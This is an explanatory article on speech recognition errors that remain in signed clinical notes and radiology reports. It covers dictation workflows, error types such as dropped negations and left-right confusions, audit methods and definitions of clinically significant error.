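# Speech recognition errors that remain in dictated clinical notes and radiology reports after clinicians sign them

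## How a dictated document is drafted, reviewed and signed

In clinical dictation, a clinician speaks a medical document aloud and a person or computer writes it down. Physicians dictate discharge summaries, operative notes and clinic notes, and radiologists dictate their reports on scans and X-rays. Typists once transcribed all of these documents. Hospitals began using speech recognition, software that turns speech into text, in the 1980s, and more adopted it from the late 1990s. The software makes mistakes, so somebody has to correct its draft. A clinician then approves the document, a step known as sign-off, and it becomes part of the patient's medical record. An error that remains in the signed document is a retained error. Researchers have audited signed documents for retained errors for about two decades, and their counts indicate how well clinicians catch errors in machine-written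 drafts.

### Three routes from voice to signature

The oldest method uses a recorder and a transcriptionist, a person trained to type or correct dictated medical text. *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) describes its use at Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town in 2010. Radiologists who chose this method spoke into an ordinary dictaphone. One of the department's two transcriptionists typed the report from the recording, and the radiologist checked it for errors before signing, so two people read the text.

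Good transcriptionists also checked the reports they typed. Adam Flanders, a neuroradiologist in Philadelphia, recalls in the Radiological Society of North America's *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports* that radiologists relied on "savvy" transcriptionists to spot errors and omissions, flag the report and send it back before release. But typists also make errors, which can be fatal. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* recounts an Alabama case in which a physician dictated a discharge summary with medication orders, and the US company hired to transcribe it subcontracted the work to two companies in India. Their employees typed an insulin dose as 80 units, ten times what the patient needed, and she died in 2008 after receiving it at another facility. A judge ordered the hospital and three other firms to pay her family $140 million,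 according to AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012).

In back-end dictation, the physician typically dictates into a telephone, a remote speech recognition engine drafts the text, a transcriptionist corrects it, and the physician reviews and signs the corrected version. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) compared successive versions of 217 notes produced this way at two health systems, in Boston and Colorado. The median dictation lasted 4 minutes 45 seconds and contained 446 words. The corrected text came back after a median of about an hour, with a range of 2 minutes to almost 39 hours. The hospital's contract with the transcription vendor usually sets this turnaround time. The median wait for the physician's review was then a little over 23 hours, and the longest was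 146 days, so physicians often read the text a day or more after dictating it.

When part of the recording is unintelligible, the transcriptionist on this route usually types a conspicuous blank flanked by question marks, which the physician should fill in before signing. Transcriptionists also tidy grammar and sometimes move material around, usually at the physician's request. The signed note can therefore differ from the recording in ways that are not errors.

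Front-end dictation removes the transcriptionist. The clinician speaks into the text fields of the electronic health record, sees the recognised words at once, corrects them alone (while dictating or later) and signs. At Tygerberg, radiologists using the speech recognition system spoke into a handheld microphone, edited the text and signed it out, with no second reader. Other tasks break up this work. A team under Li Zhou, the Boston researcher who also led the 2018 audit, filmed 15 physicians dictating real notes and divided their time among speaking, correcting mistakes, typing, navigating with the mouse and thinking. *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, Zhou's final report on a federal grant that ran from 2015 to 2019, describes the method.

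The clinician who signs is responsible for the content on all three routes, but the number of people who have looked at it by then differs. Once the transcriptionists had gone, Flanders says, responsibility for the final check of content and syntax "fell fully to the radiologist". In *Continuous speech transcription* (1997), people in the trade were already arguing over whether this was a good thing. Catherine Baxter, a consultant on transcription services, held that only a transcriptionist would notice that the doctor had said "right side" about a patient due for surgery on the left. Joe Weber, whose company sold speech recognition systems to radiologists, replied that the doctor should catch that, and that reading the notes on the spot gave the job to the person responsible for it. Weber was talking about who should answer for the error, and Baxter about who was likely to see it. Front-end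 dictation makes the doctor responsible for catching the error but does not by itself make it easier to see.

### How the software chose its words

A typical recogniser of the period combined a pronunciation dictionary with two statistical models. *Rate My Therapist*, a study that applied such a system to recordings of counselling sessions, gives a clear account of the parts. The dictionary, or lexicon, lists the words the system can write and the speech sounds that make up each one. The acoustic model describes what each speech sound is like as a signal, so that the software can score how well a stretch of audio fits a given string of sounds. The language model supplies the likelihood of a word given the words just before it, and this comes from counting. For a word *w* after a preceding word or phrase *p*,

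P(*w* | *p*) = (number of times *w* follows *p*) ÷ (number of times *p* occurs)

in some large body of text. Suppose "pleural" occurs 1,000 times in a hospital's old reports and "effusion" comes next in 600 of them. The model then gives "effusion" a probability of 0.6 after "pleural", and a word that sounds much like it but has never followed "pleural" gets next to nothing. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives a score for the whole sequence of words. The software searched for the sequence *W* with the highest value of

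P(audio | *W*) × P(*W*)

where the acoustic model supplies the first term and the language model the second. The output was the best available compromise between what the audio resembled and what people usually write. No part of the calculation referred to the patient.

The choice of words in a speech recogniser's dictionary greatly affected its accuracy, but adding more words did not always help. Zafar, Overhage and McDonald (1999), in *Continuous speech recognition for clinicians*, advised users to begin with a dictionary holding phonetic spellings of every word they expected to use. *Post-Editing Error Correction Algorithm for Speech Recognition using Bing Spelling Suggestion* (2012) treated a larger vocabulary as simply more accurate. Paats, Alumäe and colleagues (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Clinical Performance of an Estonian Speech Recognition System*, trained the language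 model of a radiology recogniser first on one year of a hospital's reports and then on five. The larger collection brought no overall gain, and results got worse for two of the 11 radiologists. They attributed this to the many rare words in the five years of reports, which gave the software more wrong answers to choose from in X-ray and ultrasound reports, where the vocabulary is fairly plain.

*Who Needs Words?* (2019) explains that a recogniser working from a word list cannot output a word missing from the list. It writes something else from the list instead. In one of Zhou's examples, a physician dictated "There is no facial hypomimia", meaning no loss of facial expression, and the software wrote "There is no facial Miami". In another note, it wrote that a patient who had been driving a Camry was "driving an Academy". *Who Needs Words?* also tested an experimental recogniser that spelled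 words letter by letter without a word list, but it recovered at most about a quarter of the missing words in clear speech.

These are real-word errors, meaning wrong words that are correctly spelled. A spellchecker flags strings of letters that are not words, which typing slips usually produce. Speech recognition software takes every word from a dictionary, so its drafts give a spellchecker nothing to flag. Even with a full dictionary, the software can choose the wrong word. Zhou also describes a note on a patient with bipolar disorder in which "She is on lithium" had become "She is on lasix", the name of a diuretic. Both are common drug names, and the words "She is on" do little to favour one over the other. Misspellings tend to come from people. In the 2018 audit, a transcriptionist correcting a draft typed "hom" for "him", which any spellchecker would have caught.

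### What the signature means

In the United States, the duty to sign comes mainly from the conditions that hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires every entry in a hospital record to be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated, in writing or electronically, by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. A separate imaging rule in the same code, *42 CFR 482.26*, requires the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service to sign reports of his or her interpretations.

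The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) explains what authentication involves in its guidance for hospital inspectors, *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009). A hospital must have a method that requires each author to take a specific action to verify that an entry is their own or their responsibility, and that it is accurate. A physician may not authenticate a dictation before it has been transcribed, and a hospital may not count a physician's failure to object within some period as approval. Nobody may give a colleague their signature stamp or electronic code. Once the author has signed, the hospital must show how it prevents alterations to the entry. A radiologist who finds a mistake after signing issues an addendum. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list the section on authentication among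 those it amends.

By signing, the author formally states that the text is accurate. Under the inspection procedures in the 2009 guidance, surveyors check a sample of records to see whether the entries are legible, complete, dated and signed by the right person, and whether each entry was signed after it was created. The procedures do not include comparing the text with the recording, and they set no standard for how closely the author should read the text. From the record alone, an inspector could hardly tell whether the author read the entry carefully or only glanced at it before signing.

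Other people can sometimes read a dictated document before its author signs it. University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023), a hospital radiology policy, prevents this outside the department by requiring a radiologist to sign each report before it leaves, in order to verify its accuracy. At the hospitals that Zhou and colleagues studied, however, other users of the electronic record could open a note before its author signed it, and some notes waited weeks or months. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows 30 days after discharge for completing the record. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* criticizes the practice of leaving documents in electronic records marked "dictated but not read", presumably so that colleagues can see them sooner, because somebody may act on the unedited text before it is corrected. An audit of signed documents would miss this kind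 of harm if the author corrected the error before signing.

### From transcriptionists to self-editing clinicians

Radiology was the first specialty to use speech recognition. Leeming, Porter and colleagues (1981), in *Computerized radiologic reporting with voice data-entry*, found that entering a report accurately by voice took significantly longer than typing it, and that keeping errors down required careful speech and considerable patience. Robbins, Horowitz and colleagues (1987), in *Speech-controlled generation of radiology reports*, used a recogniser that could hold 1,000 words, and a single list of 900 was enough to dictate about half of their reports. Few other specialties could have worked with such a small vocabulary. Baxter estimated in 1997 that radiology used some 2,000 to 5,000 medical terms, compared with roughly 70,000 in health care as a whole.

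Early systems also required a pause after every word. According to du Toit and colleagues, software that could follow continuous speech appeared in 1994, and sales claims about accuracy rose quickly. In 1997, Weber put accuracy at 97% to 99% for speakers with standard North American accents who had trained the system by reading 50 sentences aloud in a 12-minute session. By 1999, the claims for the best systems had reached 99%. That year, Zafar and colleagues reported more modest claims of above 95% accuracy at 150 words a minute on equipment costing under $2,000.

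These accuracy rates still leave many errors. At 95% accuracy and 150 words a minute, the software gets seven or eight words wrong a minute. Even at 99%, a 446-word note, the median length in the 2018 audit, would reach its editor with four or five wrong words. Pat Forbis of the American Association for Medical Transcription said in 1997 that "someone has to edit it" wherever hospitals used the technology.

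Hospitals adopted speech recognition anyway, chiefly to save time and money. Weber's pitch was that a radiologist's report would be available immediately and that a records department would need fewer transcriptionists. In 2014 *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* drew on 14 studies and concluded that speech recognition was less accurate than human transcription but shortened turnaround times and was cost-effective. A summary of that review, *Speech recognition systems key benefits to healthcare*, cites a fall in the turnaround of radiology reports from 15.7 hours to 4.7. The evidence for savings is weaker than the evidence for speed. Du Toit and colleagues cite earlier work in which the total cost of reporting rose once the researchers counted the time radiologists spent on editing. Some hospitals had little choice. Tygerberg had two transcriptionists for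 a department performing more than 160,000 examinations a year, and by 2014 the department no longer routinely used dictaphone and typist.

The move to front-end dictation came later outside radiology and was less complete. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2018 that many US institutions still used back-end systems, and a 2026 Swiss study, *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, still included dictation to a secretary among the workflows it compared with AI-drafted notes. At both of Zhou's study sites, in Boston and Colorado, front-end dictation had become the main form by the time the project's grant ended in 2019. Some clinicians who answered the project's survey felt that front-end dictation had not reduced their documentation burden, since they now had to do the editing that transcriptionists used to do.

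## Kinds of recognition error and how visible each is to a reader

Some wrong words make a dictated sentence absurd, while others leave it fluent but false. For their 2018 audit, Zhou and colleagues compared each note with a careful transcript of the recording and classified every difference that counted as an error. Their examples range from absurd errors to ones a reader could not detect from the note.

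### How the 2018 audit classified errors

Their scheme resembles an older one by Zafar, Mamlin and colleagues (2004). In *A simple error classification system for understanding sources of error*, they examined 104 uncorrected speech recognition notes from a single speaker and 44 uncorrected notes typed by transcriptionists, and sorted the errors into nine categories. Most categories describe how an error arose, such as through a mispronunciation or a gap in the dictionary, but one, "critical errors", describes how an error could affect a reader's understanding, so a dropped word could belong to both kinds of category.

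Zhou and colleagues gave each error a general type, which describes how the text differs from the dictation, and a semantic type, which describes the content affected. Two physicians also judged whether each error was clinically significant. The table lists the main general types with examples from the software's uncorrected drafts.

| General type | Meaning | Dictated | Written by the software |
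|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Words added | There is distal biliary obstruction observed | There is no distal biliary obstruction observed |
| Deletion | Words lost | CHADS2 VASC score 4 | score |
| Enunciation | The speaker slurred or mispronounced something | to find a homeopathic provider | defined homeopathic provider |
| Prefix | Right root, wrong beginning | Inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia | Adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia |
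| Suffix | Right root, wrong ending | mental status worsened | mental status worsens |
| Homophone | A different word with the same sound | serial high resolution anoscopy | cereal high resolution anoscopy |
| Dictionary | The software probably lacked the word | driving a Camry | driving an Academy |
| Nonsense | Too far from the dictation to classify | follow up in 3 to 5 days | neck veins are evaluated |
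| Number | Any error involving a number | 17-year-old female | 70-year-old female |

The types from enunciation to nonsense are all substitutions, but a number error can be an insertion, deletion or substitution. The scheme also covers spelling mistakes that transcriptionists make while editing, and punctuation errors.

The 14 semantic types include medications, diagnoses, laboratory results, procedures, symptoms and dates, along with general English and "stop words", the short words that occur in almost every sentence. In one medication error, "lamotrigine therapy", treatment with a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, became "layman will try therapy". Dengue, a viral infection, became "DKA", the abbreviation for a dangerous complication of diabetes. A temperature dictated as "T 36.7 degrees" became "T3-T7 disease", which looks like a problem in the spine.

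Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this second classification. It has no type for parts of the body, so the annotators were unsure how to classify errors in those words. It also counts negations and pronouns as stop words, so a "no" that reverses a diagnosis could be in the same class as a harmless "the", which hides how often errors involved negations. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 33 notes. Of the 171 errors both marked, they agreed on both the general and the semantic type for 71.9%.

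### What a reader needs in order to notice an error

The general type of an error is a poor guide to how easily a reader will notice it. The annotators classed "Neck veins are evaluated" as nonsense only because they knew what the physician had said. In the physical examination section of a note, it would pass as an ordinary remark. In 2004, Zafar and colleagues worked without the audio and used "nonsense" for words whose meaning they could not work out from the context, which are easy for a reader to notice.

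A reader can also notice an error without knowing what the right word was. Tholly, Wottawa and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *A Benchmark of French ASR Systems Based on Error Severity*, a study of French television broadcasts, and it applies equally to medical text. One of the signed radiology reports that du Toit and colleagues audited in Cape Town described a breathing tube with the words "ETT in situ, appears no". The last word is clearly wrong. The auditor took the intended word to be "low", but a reader might as easily guess "normal", and a tube that sits too low may need moving.

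A reader can notice some errors from the sentence alone, others only by reading the rest of the document, and others only by checking the recording, the image or the patient. Zhou distinguishes between the first two kinds in the final report on the dictation project.

Readers can spot some errors from the sentence alone. Examples are "Cereal high resolution anoscopy" and "very also arthralgias", where the physician had said "very mild" about some joint pain. The Cape Town reports contained "No boy metastases" for "No bony metastases" and a sentence that ended at "consistent with". Readers need medical vocabulary to spot other errors of this kind, such as "speculation" for "spiculation", a radiologist's term for the spiky edge of a tumour.

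Clinicians still sign documents that contain such errors. All of du Toit's examples came from reports that a radiologist had signed, and Zhou and colleagues found a signed note with "grown mass" instead of "groin mass".

Some errors are hard to notice without considering the rest of the document. In one note, the software wrote "She is on lasix" for "She is on lithium", which looks wrong only alongside the patient's diagnosis of bipolar disorder. A reader who has registered that a scan shows the neck may catch "dense fracture" for "dens fracture", because the dens is a peg of bone in the upper neck. "Severe carcinoma" is odd but readable until the reader remembers that the report is about a liver.

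To catch these errors, a reader has to remember one part of a document while reading another, and even people who are looking for errors miss some. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave three radiologists 300 Chinese reports with 335 errors that a careful reader could identify from the text alone. In one type of error, the description mentioned a clear fracture line but the conclusion said there was no definite fracture. The radiologists found and correctly categorised between 45% and 67% of the errors, and the most experienced radiologist did best.

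Radiologists did considerably better in an experiment described in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). Researchers planted 150 errors, including confusions of left and right, in 100 of 200 reports. Senior radiologists detected 89.3% of them and attending physicians 80.0%. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Wang's team gave no credit for noticing an error but putting it in the wrong category. Their test also used real errors, in reports that a junior radiologist had drafted and a senior had reviewed, so the senior had presumably already corrected the most obvious mistakes.

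Some errors leave plausible text, so a reader can discover them only by playing the recording, asking the patient or consulting another record. "The patient is a 70-year-old female" reads normally even if it is wrong. So does "The patient did agree with this recommendation", which the software wrote when the physician had said "disagreed". One list of allergies lost furosemide, gabapentin and oxcarbazepine and kept only yellow dye, and a reader could not tell from the list that anything was missing.

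Deletions are especially hard to see because they leave no wrong word in the text. Tholly and colleagues point out that when software drops an optional phrase, the remaining sentence can be complete and give no sign of the loss. Deletions were also the most common general type of error at every stage of the 2018 audit.

Recognisers favour likely sequences of words, so their errors tend to look plausible too. Tholly and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared ten recognisers on the same broadcasts. The recogniser with the fewest errors, which combined an older design with two language models, got 5.4% of content words wrong. Most readers could not have resolved well over half of those errors (3.2% of words), either because they would not notice them or because they could not tell what the speaker had said. A newer system that spelled words out character by character got 7.0%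 wrong, but only 2.2% of words were errors that most readers could not have resolved. The comparison was small, with about 1,000 content words per system and a single linguist judging them, but it suggests that a lower error rate can come with a larger share of errors that a reader cannot correct.

### Errors that are hard to place

How visible an error is also depends on the rest of the document and on who is reading. In one draft, "Rapamune 4 mg po daily" became "Verapamil 4 mg po daily". Rapamune suppresses the immune system and is used mainly in transplant patients, while verapamil treats high blood pressure and heart conditions. Most readers would need the rest of the note to notice the error, and a mention of a kidney transplant might be enough. A pharmacist could spot it from the line alone, because verapamil tablets usually start at 40 mg. Without any mention of a transplant, a reader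 who did not know the usual doses would need the recording or the patient's medication list to find the error.

If a note gives the patient's age as 70 but goes on to mention her school or her paediatrician, an attentive reader will see that something is wrong. The inserted "no" in the report of biliary obstruction, a blockage of the bile duct, would also be easier to notice if a plan to relieve the blockage appeared two paragraphs later. If the same line appeared alone in a summary, there would be nothing to contradict it.

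A missing "as needed" is harder to detect. The physician dictated "Oxycodone 5 mg oral q4h PRN for pain", but the software dropped "PRN", the abbreviation for "as needed". This left an instruction to take the opioid every four hours whether or not the patient needed it. The new line is still a valid, ordinary prescription, so a reader could not tell from the text that a word was missing unless the note repeated the instruction elsewhere.

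This error passed through every stage and into the signed note, even though the transcriptionist had the recording and the physician had decided how the patient should take the drug. Either could have caught it, but only by comparing the specific word with what was said or intended, and a sentence that reads well gives people no reason to check.

### Left, right, "a" and "no"

The words that indicate which side of the body is affected, or whether a disease is present, are mostly short and common. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) lists short, frequent words among the common sources of transcription error. In dictations that Zhou's team filmed, the only recognition errors that physicians failed to correct were in non-medical words, including pronouns and negations.

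The largest body of evidence on these words comes from University Hospital Basel. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) analysed the changes that senior radiologists made to reports by residents (doctors in training). A resident dictated a report with speech recognition, reviewed the case with a senior, then corrected and submitted the report. A senior then edited and signed it. Software compared the submitted and signed versions word by word for 78,625 reports from September 2017 to December 2018. The software could not track reports that seniors dictated and signed immediately, and the researchers excluded changes that residents made before submitting.

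Seniors changed an average of 4.1 words per report, adding 2.2 and deleting 1.9, in reports that averaged 131 words. They changed the most words in MRI reports (6.7) and CT reports (6.4), and very few in plain X-ray reports (0.2). Neuroradiologists changed the most, at 9.2 words per report. The findings section had fewer changes than the concluding impression, at 1.3 words against 2.8.

In almost every section of the report, the words that seniors most often added or deleted were *eine*, *keine*, *links* and *rechts*, which the study translates as "one", "none", "left" and "right". Seniors added or deleted each of them once every 9 to 14 reports. Together, the four words made up between 8.0% and 9.7% of all additions or deletions, depending on the section. The highest share was among deletions from the impression, which involved 19,746 different words.

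The German pair is easier to confuse than its English equivalent. *Eine Blutung* ("a haemorrhage") and *keine Blutung* ("no haemorrhage") differ only by the initial "k", and both are grammatical. An English report would usually use "a" or "no", which sound less alike, but English dictation can still drop or add the whole word "no". Du Toit and colleagues give the example of "no intracranial haemorrhage" appearing as "intracranial haemorrhage".

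Vosshenrich and colleagues attribute many of the changes involving *eine* and *keine* to speech recognition, and many of those involving left and right to residents confusing the sides. Residents have to describe an image from the patient's point of view, and the patient's left appears on the viewer's right. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had no recordings to test them against. Atiku and colleagues nevertheless list both confusions as speech recognition mistakes. If a resident said "left" but meant "right", the software may have transcribed the word correctly. The report would then match the audio, and a reader could find the mistake only by checking the image or the patient.

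Many of the changes probably did not correct wrong words, because seniors also moved text between sections and added findings that the resident had missed. In the impressions of CT reports, the word they added most often after those four words was "recommended", which looks like new advice. New sentences often contain *eine* or *links*, so the count for left and right sets only an upper limit on confusions of side. Replacing "left" with "right" deletes one word and adds the other, so each swap counts as one change in each word's total. Even if every change had been part of a swap, there would have been about one swap for every 14 reports.

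The study also compared departments that wrote free prose with two that used templates, some already filled in with normal findings. Seniors changed a tenth as many words in the findings where residents used templates, 0.2 per report against 2.0. Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that templates did not affect the most common errors, but their counts show only that the four words made up roughly the same share of a much smaller number of changes. Seniors added *keine* to the findings about 0.9 times per 100 body imaging reports, which used templates (103 times in 11,694 reports), and about 4.5 times per 100 neuroradiology reports, which did not (817 times in 17,959). The departments differ in other ways too, so the templates may not explain the whole difference.

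The Basel figures cover problems that seniors caught before signing, so they don't measure how many errors survived. The seniors also had the images and had usually discussed the case, so they could catch a wrong side much more easily than someone reading only the text. Vosshenrich and colleagues cite earlier studies that found left-right errors in only about one in 1,800 to one in 2,100 finished reports, and they interpret the difference from their own figure as a sign that review by seniors works.

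Other evidence suggests that laterality errors are more common in the record. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found them in 120 of 10,000 X-ray reports from three hospitals in Taiwan, or about one in 83. A radiologist checked each report for contradictions with the doctor's order and within the report itself. The study included only examinations for which the order named a side, which raises the rate, and it does not link the errors to speech recognition. The rate was higher in reports that covered several examinations together (1.47%) than in other reports (0.57%).

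Even with the order, a reader cannot always tell whether a report names the wrong side. Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray and an X-ray of the left shoulder, and the report mentions a fracture of the right collarbone. That must be a mistake if it appears under the left shoulder heading, but it could be true under the chest heading, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones. Weng and colleagues counted ambiguous cases as correct because confirming an error would have required looking at the image, so their count leaves out any report that named the wrong side without contradicting itself or the order. Software that compares the image with the wording can catch some of these errors, according to the 2026 review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

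## What audits count as an error and as a clinically significant one

The Taiwanese study of laterality errors counted a report as correct unless its text contradicted itself or the doctor's order. Anyone who audits dictated documents must similarly decide what to compare them with, whether to count errors or documents with errors, which mistakes to ignore, and who judges whether an error is clinically significant. Two teams that decide differently could read the same reports and publish error rates that differ several-fold.

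### Auditing with and without the recording

Zhou and colleagues had recordings of all 217 notes in their 2018 audit. A pharmacy or medical student, supervised by two physicians, wrote a reference transcript of each one, playing the audio repeatedly at different speeds and using the transcriptionist's version as a guide. When part of a recording was inaudible, the team consulted the patient's record, for example by checking a partly audible prescription against the medication list. Annotators then compared every version of the note with the reference transcript.

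Even with a transcript, deciding what is an error takes judgement. Physicians had added information to 59 of the notes before signing them, and transcriptionists had made stylistic changes to 180. The annotators recorded these changes, and cases where a physician had misspoken, separately from errors. They also overlooked many errors. In the 33 notes used to test agreement, both annotators marked only 171 of the 329 errors that at least one of them found. Most of the other 158 were minor changes to ordinary English words, though 32 involved clinical information. Zhou and colleagues did not require both annotators to review the full set, so their totals are probably somewhat low.

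A speaker's own slip, such as "left" for "right", matches the recording, so an audit of this kind will not find it.

Many auditors have only the signed text. Du Toit and colleagues had a single observer read reports from the hospital's image archive. *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, by Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai, describes a much larger text-only audit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. There, 13 transcriptionists proofread reports that 147 radiologists had edited and signed themselves. Each month they read a random 5% of every radiologist's reports, for a total of 213,977 between January 2011 and April 2014.

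A proofreader who has only the text will miss an error such as the inserted "no" in the report of biliary obstruction. Text-only audits therefore undercount errors that read fluently, and nobody can tell from the text by how much. Too large a share of the errors they find are ones like "No boy metastases", which a reader can usually correct.

An auditor without the audio also has to guess what caused an error. One Cape Town report contained the unfinished sentence "Calcified haematoma in the right frontal lobe consistent with". The software may have lost the ending, the radiologist may have accidentally deleted it while editing, or someone may have interrupted the dictation.

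In a Mayo Clinic study of speech recognition, 20,759 reports contained errors, and in 10,151 of them the worst error was a spelling mistake. Speech recognition software does not misspell words, so these mistakes were presumably typed. Ringler and colleagues suggest the same, and take the mistakes as a sign that many radiologists preferred typing to dictating. About half of the reports counted as having errors may therefore contain nothing worse than a typing error.

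Other researchers compare an earlier version of the document with the signed one, as the Basel study did. *Asynchronous Speech Recognition Affects Physician Editing of Notes* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2018) does this for 649 hospital progress notes by nine physicians in Seattle. The physicians dictated into portable recorders on their ward rounds and edited the software's draft later at a workstation. Nobody kept the recordings, so the researchers could not tell which changes corrected the software and which revised what the physician had said. Replacing "the novolin lower dose" with "the now lowered dose" almost certainly corrected the software, since Novolin is a brand of insulin and the sentence was about a painkiller. But when a physician inserted "today" into a sentence about switching to oral pain medication, the software may have missed the word or the physician may have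 added it while editing.

Lybarger and colleagues dealt with this by sorting changes by length. In a small test, two physicians read set texts aloud, and 98% of the software's errors involved no more than four consecutive tokens (words, punctuation marks or line breaks). The researchers therefore classed changes of up to four tokens as "short edits", which should include most corrections. They acknowledge that the rule is imperfect. A physician who added "No nausea or vomiting" was supplying new information, but the addition is only four words long, so it counted as a short edit. A bigger drawback for studying retained errors is that comparing versions misses any error the physician left unchanged, because it appears in both.

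### Errors per word and errors per document

Zhou and colleagues calculated a word-level error rate for each version of a note:

errors per 100 words = 100 × (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

This resembles the word error rate that speech researchers use, but a deletion here means the loss of one or more words. Losing three drugs from an allergy list can therefore count as one error, where the usual rate would count three.

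The error rate also depends on the denominator. Lybarger and colleagues divided short edits by the length of the dictated draft, because physicians had added so much text while editing that the final note's length was a poor basis for comparison. The drafts averaged 779 tokens and the final notes 1,151. On average, 69 tokens of the final note came from short edits, which is 6% of the final note but would be almost 9% of the draft.

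Many audits report a document error rate instead, meaning the share of documents with at least one error. This figure depends heavily on length. If each word has the same small probability *p* of being wrong, and errors fall at random, the chance that a document of *n* words contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Zhou and colleagues found 0.3 errors per 100 words in signed notes. If radiology reports had the same rate, *p* would be 0.003, and the formula would give 1 − 0.997^50, or about 14%, for a 50-word X-ray report and 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45%, for a 200-word CT report. The CT reports would look about three times as bad, even though the error rate per word was the same.

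Ringler and colleagues found a gap of this size between reports on cross-sectional imaging, such as CT and MRI, and X-ray reports. The cross-sectional reports were 3.4 times as likely to contain an error. They name length as a possible factor but did not track it. They also recorded only the worst error in each report, so their data cannot provide the error rate per word needed to test this explanation. The 2018 audit offers some support for it. Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between the length of a note and its errors per 100 words, either in the software's drafts or after editing, so longer notes had more chances to contain an error only because they had more words.

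In practice, errors cluster in some notes more than others. The dictations in the 2018 audit averaged 507 words. If errors were scattered at random at 0.3 per 100 words, about 78% of notes of that length would contain at least one, but only 42.4% of the signed notes did. Variation in length explains part of the gap, but most of it must be because errors were concentrated in a minority of notes. Clustering lowers the expected share of documents with errors more for long reports than for short ones, so length probably affects that share somewhat less than the worked example suggests.

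The document error rate is also of little use when errors are common. In the 2018 audit, 96.3% of the software's unedited drafts contained at least one error. A recogniser that made half as many mistakes would still leave around 19 in a note of average length, so the document error rate would barely change even though the word-level rate would fall by half.

A figure can also lose its unit or its context when other writers repeat it. *Is Speech Recognition Viable in the ED?*, Knudson's 2017 article in a trade magazine, discusses an audit of 100 emergency department notes in which 15% of the errors were "critical". *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, a review for clinicians, says that 15% of emergency notes contain a clinically significant error. The share of errors and the share of notes are different statistics that both happened to be 15% in that audit. The review also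 gives a rate of one clinically significant error in every 250 words "in electronic records", which is the 2018 audit's figure for drafts before anyone corrected them. In the signed notes, Zhou and colleagues found 21 such errors in about 110,000 words, or roughly one in 5,200.

Reporting several measures together would prevent much of this confusion. In a review of 122 articles on speech recognition in clinical documentation, Zhou found that most error analyses gave the percentage of wrong words, the number of documents with errors or the average number of errors per document, but few gave all three.

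### Spelling and punctuation

Spelling made a large difference to the Mayo Clinic's total, as the 10,151 reports show. Punctuation probably matters less. Ringler and colleagues ignored it, while Zhou and colleagues counted it in their 2018 audit and found that it accounted for only five of the 328 errors in signed notes.

A punctuation mark can still replace an important word. Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks* describes a 25-year-old woman with an infected arm. The emergency physician dictated that she had missed her "period", and the software treated the word as a command to type a full stop. She returned the next day with a worsening infection and received a prescription for an antibiotic that doctors should not give during pregnancy. An auditor who ignored punctuation might still have noticed a missing word, but would have had to work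 out which word it was to see why it mattered.

### Four definitions of a significant error

Auditors agree that a wrong "the" is less serious than a wrong drug, but they differ on which errors count as clinically significant. The table applies four definitions to two errors. One is a nonsense phrase from a signed Cape Town report, "anterior and posterior in the osseous artery" ("osseous" means bony, and no such artery exists). The other is the inserted "no" that makes a report describe an obstructed bile duct as clear.

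| Audit | An error is significant if | Nonsense phrase | Inserted "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note, and so affect care, billing or a lawsuit | Depends on what the physician said | Yes |
| Ringler and colleagues | the transcriptionist could not readily determine the intended meaning from the report | Yes | No |
| du Toit and colleagues | it could be unclear to clinicians or affect how they manage the patient | Yes | Yes, if the auditor notices it |
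| Emergency department audit, as Knudson describes it | it could have affected decisions about the patient's care | Depends on what the physician said | Yes, if the auditor notices it |

The Mayo Clinic definition wrongly treats the nonsensical phrase as a more serious error than the false statement. A clinician who reads about an osseous artery knows that something is wrong and can phone the radiologist, but one who reads that there is no obstruction has no reason to call and may not arrange treatment for a blocked duct. Yet the transcriptionist would class the nonsensical phrase as material, the Mayo audit's word for significant, and not the false statement, because its meaning is clear.

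The Mayo paper's abstract defines a material error differently, as one that the transcriptionists believed altered the interpretation of the report. The inserted "no" would count under that definition, but this would make little practical difference, because a transcriptionist without the recording would still have to notice the word.

The same limit applies at Tygerberg, where the definition clearly covers a dropped "no" before "intracranial haemorrhage", but the observer could find such an error only if something else in the report contradicted it. Of the four definitions in the table, only Zhou's was used with a method that could reliably show the judges errors that reverse a sentence's meaning but still read naturally.

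An error that makes sense in context can still be harmful. Scott Weiner, one of the emergency physicians behind the audit that Knudson describes, told her that most of the errors made sense from the context, "so there were no adverse clinical implications". That is fair for a garbled word that a reader can decode, but not for an error that reverses a sentence's meaning and still reads fluently, because the reader comes away with the wrong meaning.

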